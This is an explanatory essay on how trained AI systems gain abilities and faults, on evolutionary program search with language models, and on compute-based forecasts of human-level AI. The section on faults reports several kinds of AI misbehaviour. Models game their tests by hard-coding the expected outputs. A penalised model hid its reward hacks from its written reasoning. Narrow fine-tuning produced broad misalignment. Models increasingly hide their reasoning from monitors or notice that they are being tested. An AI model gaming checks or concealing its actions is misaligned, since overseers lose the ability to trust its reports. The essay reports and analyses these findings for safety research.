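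The underlying improvement in this example is smooth, but the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer, since a password that is nine-tenths correct is useless. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument makes the jump easier to predict. A developer can measure accuracy per token in small models, extrapolate it, and calculate when whole answers will start to come out right, but only for tasks the developer has thought of in advance.

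Some abilities appear suddenly no matter which metric is used. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task for which a transformer needs a minimum number of layers at each level of difficulty. Induction heads are a simpler case, since an ordinary transformer needs two layers to form one. These thresholds are limits on what an architecture can compute, and they are easiest to find in tasks that researchers design to reveal them.

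Random differences between training runs produce another kind of jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps, but models of the same size can still split into two groups depending on their random starting weights. If one training run in ten produces a model with an ability, the average score over many runs is low. That average rises gradually with size, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so they see only one of the possible outcomes.

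### Faults from the same process

The seekers rode a box by exploiting a quirk of the simulator, which let an agent move a box while standing on it. This looks ingenious in a game, but when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring of a task that people care about, researchers call it *reward gaming* or *reward hacking*. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. This happens because training favours whatever earns the reward, whether or not the model has solved the problem.

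Google reported in October 2026 on what happened when a penalty for such shortcuts affected a model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe this as an accident and use it to explain why Google avoids penalising what a model writes while it reasons. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. Over the course of training:

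- words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent;
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the silence.

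Training can also produce a fault very different from anything in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

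Other data can do the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-weight version of Llama on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. One explanation is that gradient descent changes something general, such as the kind of character the model imitates, more easily than it instils a bad habit confined to code or finance. If so, the misalignment comes from the same kind of generalisation that makes trained models useful, applied to bad examples.

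### How much of a trained model anyone can explain

Engineers could anticipate more of these faults if they understood how a trained network works. For a long time, the main goal of a team at Anthropic was to explain a network's mechanisms completely by breaking the network into understandable parts. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved away from this goal towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says a complete explanation has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

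Lindsey's other reasons are that models have behaved badly in ways that need investigating now, and that they are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than the company's earlier models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's written reasoning therefore reveals less than it used to, even if nobody penalises the model for writing it.

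One alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes a list of internal numbers in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain information about the numbers. They found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had concluded it was being tested but didn't say so. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so they checked important findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, such tools now help Anthropic monitor its models, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

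Other researchers think the difficulty of understanding networks has been exaggerated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence, which led to the usual view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts and are therefore hopeless to study. In a preliminary audit of one 32-billion-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative signals are counted separately. Cammarata's earlier project, in 2023, found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) develops the same case.

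*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, similarly found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron, for example, has the same simple output for two unrelated kinds of input. It helps a model produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel.

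These results make the parts of a network look more understandable, but knowing what each neuron does is not nearly enough to predict how the whole model will behave. Cammarata estimates that 2% to 4% of the neuron signals are not yet understood, which would be tens of thousands in that model alone. Even induction heads, which researchers can describe step by step, turned out to contribute less to learning from examples than many had believed.

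### Steering what fills the gaps

Engineers can influence what training produces even when they can't fully explain it. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. When DeepSeek made R1, the model it released for general use, it first trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced accuracy.

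The framing of training data also makes a large difference. Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for teaching a computer security class. The model did not become broadly misaligned. In the original experiment, the intention implied by the examples had apparently spread to other topics, and a developer who knows this can change the examples.

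Repair after training has been less successful. The Llama experiment on financial advice tested adding a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty, taken from the model before it went wrong. Two versions of this method raised the score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%. But a more honest model can still recommend something harmful, and the two versions cut the rate of misaligned answers only from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%.

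Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that harmful training on a narrow task misaligns a model's answers to some questions more than others. The model's internal activity as it processes a question before this training helps predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards, so engineers might be able to identify vulnerable topics in advance. But when they varied the learning schedule, Zhang and colleagues found no convincing way for the model to learn the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned in general.

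Steering seems to work best when engineers can directly measure what they want, as with the language of R1's reasoning. Google's penalty, by contrast, changed how the model described its shortcuts without reducing them. Engineers also have to think of the right test. Betley and colleagues trained a model on code and discovered the wider damage by asking it about other subjects. A developer who tested only its programming would have missed the damage.

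## Evolutionary search with language models proposing the changes

Language models trained on large amounts of code can edit programs sensibly, and researchers now use them in place of random mutation. In Tierra and Avida, a mutation was a random change to a bit or an instruction. A language model can rewrite a whole function in ways that a programmer might try.

### How the loop works

A small example comes from Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. They wanted to fill as many cells of a grid as possible without ever filling all nine cells where some three rows cross some three columns. For each size of grid, the search went as follows:

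1. People wrote a starting program that outputs a grid with few filled cells, and a second program that scores grids.
2. The system picked a program from its population, based on the scores, and showed the code to a language model.
3. The model rewrote the code to try to improve it.
4. The system ran the new program, scored its output and added it to the population.
5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 at least 300 times.

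A valid grid earned a point for each filled cell, doubled if it tied the best count so far and quadrupled if it beat it. Each program also output a second grid, which could break the rule and earned up to half a point for breaking it less often than a random grid would. In a grid of 11 by 21 with 116 cells filled, a random arrangement breaks the rule in about 450 places. The search found an arrangement that never breaks it. Mathematicians had already proved that 117 is impossible, so 116 is the maximum for that size. The search also established the maximum for two other sizes, at a cost of $15 to $30 each. But it found the best grid for only four of seven sizes with known answers.

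*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division of labour, in which the language model introduces variation and the user's scoring program is the fitness function. The variation is far from blind, because the model has learned from human code and mathematics and people choose how to present the problem. Bhan and colleagues, for example, used grids because language models handle the equivalent problem about networks of points poorly, and they told the model not to fall back on pure random search.

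### FunSearch and the test against random mutation

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in 2023, made this approach well known. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to look for *cap sets*, which are collections of grid points with no three in a line, counting lines that wrap round the edges. A grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each has 3^8 = 6,561 points. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in that grid.

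People wrote most of the program, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities, starting from a version that gives every point a zero. Each prompt contained two earlier versions in order of score, and the model wrote the next. The system kept several separate populations of programs. From time to time it emptied the worst half of the populations and restarted each with a good program from a surviving population.

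The search was unreliable, and only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set. On a related problem, where a perfect answer contains 3,003 lists of numbers, FunSearch succeeded in two of five runs and needed about two million programs, at a cost of $800 to $1,400.

In the supplement to the paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered. They replaced the language model with hand-designed random edits, which they had adjusted while looking at successful programs. After more than 50 million programs, no run had come within 240 of the full 3,003. The search also failed if the model had to write the whole program without the human-written framework, or if its prompts never included earlier successes. Human design, the model's knowledge and selection were all necessary on this problem. The random edits still did better than the researchers had expected, which they credit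 to the framework and selection.

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) called the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted and didn't think the technique was particularly promising for mathematics. The results of FunSearch's successor a year later make the judgement about mathematics look too pessimistic.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve applies the loop to much larger programs. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels reduces the 4-by-4 case to 7 × 7 = 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports a procedure that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The saving is only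 2%, but it applies again each time a larger matrix is split into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks.

According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve started with a minimal code skeleton and designed much of a gradient-based search program, which then found this procedure. Fifteen mutations changed the optimizer, the starting weights and the loss, among other things. Evolution therefore helped design a learning process, and gradient descent did the detailed search inside it.

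*Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* reports that on more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google Cloud says that AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources through better scheduling, and made one component of the Gemini language models run 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve has therefore slightly sped up the production of the language models that propose its changes, though a 1% reduction is far from a process that accelerates itself.

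### An agent that edits its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They evolved coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code.

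The population began with one agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined the records of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The system kept any resulting agent that could still edit code, even one that scored badly, because it might lead to a good one later.

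The best agents solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two control versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents. The other always built on the latest agent and kept no archive.

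Evolution improved the tools and procedures around the language model, such as those for editing files and reviewing work, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself, which is plausible because self-improvement here is a coding task. They wrote fixed rules for choosing parents, although *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems that can edit their own procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

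### Evolving learning algorithms and networks

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) applies AlphaEvolve to methods for learning to play games with hidden information, such as poker. In one family of methods, a program plays against itself and keeps a running total of its *regret* for each possible action, meaning how much better that action would have done. It then favours actions with positive regret. If the totals are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, it will next raise 75% of the time and call 25%. The final strategy is an average of the strategies it used over all the rounds.

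AlphaEvolve started from a good human-designed algorithm and rewrote the code that adds up regrets, turns them into choices and averages the strategies. The fitness function measured how little a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply in four small games. The evolved algorithm was the hardest to exploit in 15 of 18 games.

The evolved algorithm was also needlessly complicated. Li and colleagues removed parts one at a time and built a simpler version from the ideas that mattered most, such as leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average. On the four games used for selection, players using the simpler version were typically about six times as exploitable as those using the original, but on the other games they were about a quarter less exploitable. Evolution had produced some generally useful ideas and others that mainly suited the games used for selection. Li and colleagues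 warn that the result comes from a single evolutionary run and that choosing what to keep took human judgement. Most of the evidence that the algorithms generalise comes from larger versions of the games used in the search.

In architecture search, the language model can also replace the list of building blocks that people used to write. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) starts with no architecture. One model proposes a design, another writes the code, and the system trains the network briefly to score it. The system keeps every design in a family tree and chooses which branch to extend by averaging the best scores among a design's descendants, so a few failures don't rule out a promising branch.

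On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best network had an error rate of 2.05% after a search that took 0.63 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day). AmoebaNet-B, which came from the evolutionary architecture search of 2018, had an error rate of 2.55% after 3,150 GPU-days. The new network has more than twice as many weights as AmoebaNet-B, but another new network with fewer weights than AmoebaNet-B had an error rate of 2.38%. The search times come from separate publications and leave out the training of the language models, so they don't show that evolution has become 5,000 times more efficient. The search also began with "no architecture" only in a limited sense, because GPT-4.1, which proposed the designs, had learned from text written after decades of work on neural networks.

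A weaker language model can waste most of the search on invalid proposals. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) used a model with 7 billion weights to change the widths of a network's layers. Of its 220 proposals, 200 were invalid, often because a changed layer no longer fitted the next one.

### What selection adds to repeated sampling

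If a language model already knows many good designs, repeatedly asking it for new ones might work as well as evolving earlier ones. Yu and colleagues tested this with a smaller model and 100 attempts per run. Independent designs averaged 96.71% accuracy, and evolved designs averaged 97.25%. Evolution removed about a sixth of the errors, but most of the performance came from what the model already knew.

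A different challenge came from *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), which describes an agent designed to work more like a scientist. The agent stated a hypothesis, predicted a score, wrote code, tested it and explained any difference between the predicted and actual scores. After about 2,100 model calls, it had produced an algorithm for finding patterns in DNA that beat a standard tool and ran 11 times faster. Smith contrasted that number of calls with FunSearch's two million programs. But the problems were different, and Smith's calls averaged about 106,000 tokens, so the number of calls is a poor guide to how much compute each method needs.

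In a revision of November 2026, Smith reversed the original conclusion. Controlled tests gave each version of the agent 15 attempts on a set of practice problems:

| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 |
| Best of 15 independent answers | 0.846 |
| Simple loop with the problem, the test and the last attempt | 0.890 |

The full procedure also used seven to eight times as many tokens as the independent answers. Smith now credits sampling and selection, and thinks the designers of AlphaEvolve and similar systems were right to rely on them.

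The simple loop's lead disappeared on real DNA data, where its best algorithm scored 0.874 and the best independent answer scored 0.876. In another version of the agent, one run kept improving on the practice problems while its score on real data fell from 0.844 to 0.699. Smith's experiment covers one model and one task, but it supports selection more clearly than evolving one program from another. On FunSearch's problem, by contrast, independent answers fell far short of a perfect set. Repeated modification may matter most when a good solution requires many successive improvements, and least when the solution mainly combines techniques the model can already produce.

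### What the search inherits

Many of these searches needed remarkably few candidates, but none of them started with nothing:

| Search | What people supplied | Score | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, on the 3,003-item problem | A program with one function left to improve | Size of the set | About 2 million |
| Bhan and colleagues' grids | A simple working program | Filled cells, with partial credit | At least 300 per grid size |
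| Darwin Gödel Machine | A working coding agent | Coding tasks solved | 80 per run |
| EvoTreeNAD | The task, data and training procedure | Accuracy after brief training, with some credit for small size | Up to 300 per run |

All four also started with a trained language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that repeating the two-million-program search with StarCoder, an open model, would take about 0.5% of the energy used to train StarCoder. Nearly all the energy would therefore have gone into training a designed architecture before evolution began.

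The cost of testing also limits the search. Checking a cap set takes little compute, but judging a new training method requires training models with it. If each test cost $10, a search that needed two million of them would cost $20 million.

Writing the scoring function can take more human effort than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts worked for many months to discover which constraints and rewards would guide the search to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw the first results.

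These systems combine all three routes. People design the starting point and the score, gradient descent produces a model that can propose sensible changes, and selection keeps the changes that work. With this setup, selection takes a practical amount of compute and can improve on the best human designs. This does little to help someone evolving intelligence from scratch, who would have no trained model to propose the mutations.

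## How forecasts based on evolution and the brain turned out

Several forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation a brain or evolution used, then asking when engineers could use as much. Such a forecast also depends on how efficient engineers' methods are. Needing as much computation as evolution did would mean their methods were no more efficient than natural selection, so success with far less would show that they had found a more efficient method.

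### Moravec's forecast for 2010

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec projected human-level machines by about 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) retells his argument as an imaginary conversation. Moravec started with the retina, the part of the brain whose calculations people understood best, and used it to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He then extended the trend in computer speeds to predict when supercomputers would match this. Supercomputers reached that speed in time, but human-level AI did not follow.

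A computer fast enough to run a mind may be far too slow to train one. At 10^13 operations per second, Moravec's figure for the speed of a brain, a machine would take about 3,000 years to do the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra attributes to a human brain from birth to age 32. Forecasters also disagreed about the brain's speed. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated it at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure.

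### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computation needed for training instead. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey in which the report was the second most common source for people's views on when transformative AI would arrive.

Assuming the methods of 2020, Cotra made six alternative estimates, which she called biological anchors:

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median | Weight |
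|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training is roughly comparable to a person growing up | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network slightly larger than a brain gets useful feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | A network has about as many weights as the genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
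| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after about a year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

The *horizon* is how much experience a model needs before it can tell whether a change in its behaviour helped. A model predicting the next word finds out immediately, but one learning to run a research project might have to wait months. For the three horizon anchors,

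training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds in the horizon × number of examples

Cotra assumed 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain. She worked out the number of examples from the number of weights, which she put at about 3 × 10^14. Her median for the medium horizon corresponds to about 10^14 examples:

10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

The lifetime anchor started at 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because trained systems needed far more experience than people do. For example, AlphaStar had trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used without producing transformative AI, and gave less probability to slightly larger amounts. This raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

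The evolution anchor had little effect on her central estimate but mattered more for the chance of a very long wait. The three anchors that require the least compute have a combined weight of 35%, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the median lies near that anchor.

To turn computation estimates into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

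### A poor estimate but a possible ceiling

Yudkowsky thinks all such forecasts make the same mistake of assuming that engineers will use computation much as brains or evolution do. A similar comparison fails for energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers use electricity so differently from the way brains use food. The amount of computation engineers need depends on how much they know about building minds, and nobody can plot that knowledge on a graph as Moravec plotted computer speeds.

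One of these differences is speed. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so a brain can fit only about 100 successive steps into a quick act of perception. A chip can perform billions of successive steps in a second. Yudkowsky therefore expects a skilled designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than a brain uses.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report as a source of rough limits. He agreed that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training the report describes. But the report projected that by 2100 someone could afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed, and developers would have decades to find a better method. He therefore put the chance of transformative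 AI by 2100 at about two in three.

The evolution anchor is meant to answer people who think brains reason in some way that current methods can't reproduce. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky replies that a rerun of natural selection should rediscover whatever is special about brains. He calls the anchor very conservative because machine learning can progress much faster than selection. In response to the comparison with watts, Karnofsky said that power would be worth forecasting if AI improved systematically as it used more power, as it does with more computation.

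Yudkowsky's objection is strong against treating 10^41 FLOP as a best guess, but weaker against treating it as an upper limit, because he argues that engineers can use computation more efficiently than biology. However, 10^41 FLOP might not be enough to rerun evolution, since Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings and any planets where intelligence failed to evolve. The figure can still be a safe upper limit if engineers have a method that needs much less computation.

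### Faster growth than forecast

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander compared some of Cotra's assumptions with what had happened, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). He used John Crox's comparison of forecast and actual growth in *effective compute*, which drew on Epoch AI's data. Effective compute is the physical computation used for training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's forecast implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year.

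Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about 3 times as efficient. Dividing out these gains leaves physical computation, which grew 3.6-fold a year against an implied forecast of about 2.8-fold. Longer training runs, which the forecast left out, explain part of the rest.

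Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not practise on it directly as they could on an image benchmark. The actual rate was a halving about every eight months, so even the study's unadjusted rate would have been too slow. Alexander points out that matching an old image classifier was an easy task with little left to gain, while progress on harder tasks has been much faster.

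GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's median for the medium horizon is about 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. Effective compute would take about 21 years to grow that much at a constant 3.6-fold a year, or about 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median date was later still, because she expected some of the growth to slow down.

Tom Davidson had published a version of the model in 2023 in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Alexander also cites the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who criticized Cotra for treating variables such as algorithmic progress as fixed values when they were very uncertain. This made the model's probability of AI arriving early too low.

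None of this tests the anchors themselves, because faster growth brings every anchor closer, whichever one is right. The years 2030 and 2052 are also still in the future. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it has to go, but he concedes that the fit might be luck.

Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He expected AI well before 2050, which now looks more likely than it did. But he also suspected that scaling up GPT's design with the training methods of the time would not get much further than he expected GPT-4 to get. That exact claim is untested because developers have since added new kinds of training, but they got much further while still using large neural networks. Alexander found no change by early 2026 as fundamental as the one Yudkowsky had predicted.

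### Late 2026 as a test of the ceiling

The research organisation METR measures an AI system by its *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. This is different from Cotra's training horizon. In March 2025 the longest time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

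In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a new median of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, when METR estimated 12 hours for the leading model, with a range of 5 to 66, she already thought her forecast was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure is close to her January median, but METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so the two aren't directly comparable.

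By then AI models had also disproved Erdős's conjecture and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have expected these abilities only from a system close to human level.

Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so we have to allow for better algorithms when comparing these systems with them. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, the total gain would be about 730-fold (3^6). Training a model with as much computation as Grok 4 would then be equivalent to using about 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. Even a hundred times more computation would be equivalent to only about 4 × 10^31 FLOP, which is about 2.5 billion times less than the evolution anchor.

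Designing an architecture and training it has produced research-level mathematics and day-long software work with a tiny fraction of the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimated for evolution. Her estimate was a safe upper bound for those abilities, but it was so high that it barely helped predict when they would arrive.

The same calculation puts current models above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP. They haven't yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so that median was probably too low an estimate for transformative AI. But new technologies take time to spread, so the models' economic effects may still be to come.

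### Disagreement about human level

Whether the ceiling has held for human-level AI depends on what counts as human level. Cotra defines it by AI's effects on the world, while Karnofsky defines it as AI that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Solving a famous problem or reaching a certain time horizon is not the same as meeting either definition.

AI systems are weaker where success is harder to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

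*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR's benchmark may therefore greatly overstate how long AI can work unaided on ordinary research.

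On the other hand, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shifted strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, after METR found evidence that AI was already roughly doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. This evidence is compatible with the failures that METR and Hong found, because AI can speed up research that much while people still choose the questions and judge the results.

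The evolution anchor has therefore not yet been fully tested under a definition that covers all human work. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, training runs would reach the equivalent of 10^41 FLOP in 2020 terms between about 2036 and 2038. Such growth may well be unaffordable for that long. But if it continued and AI still could not do human work, even Cotra's highest anchor would have been too low.
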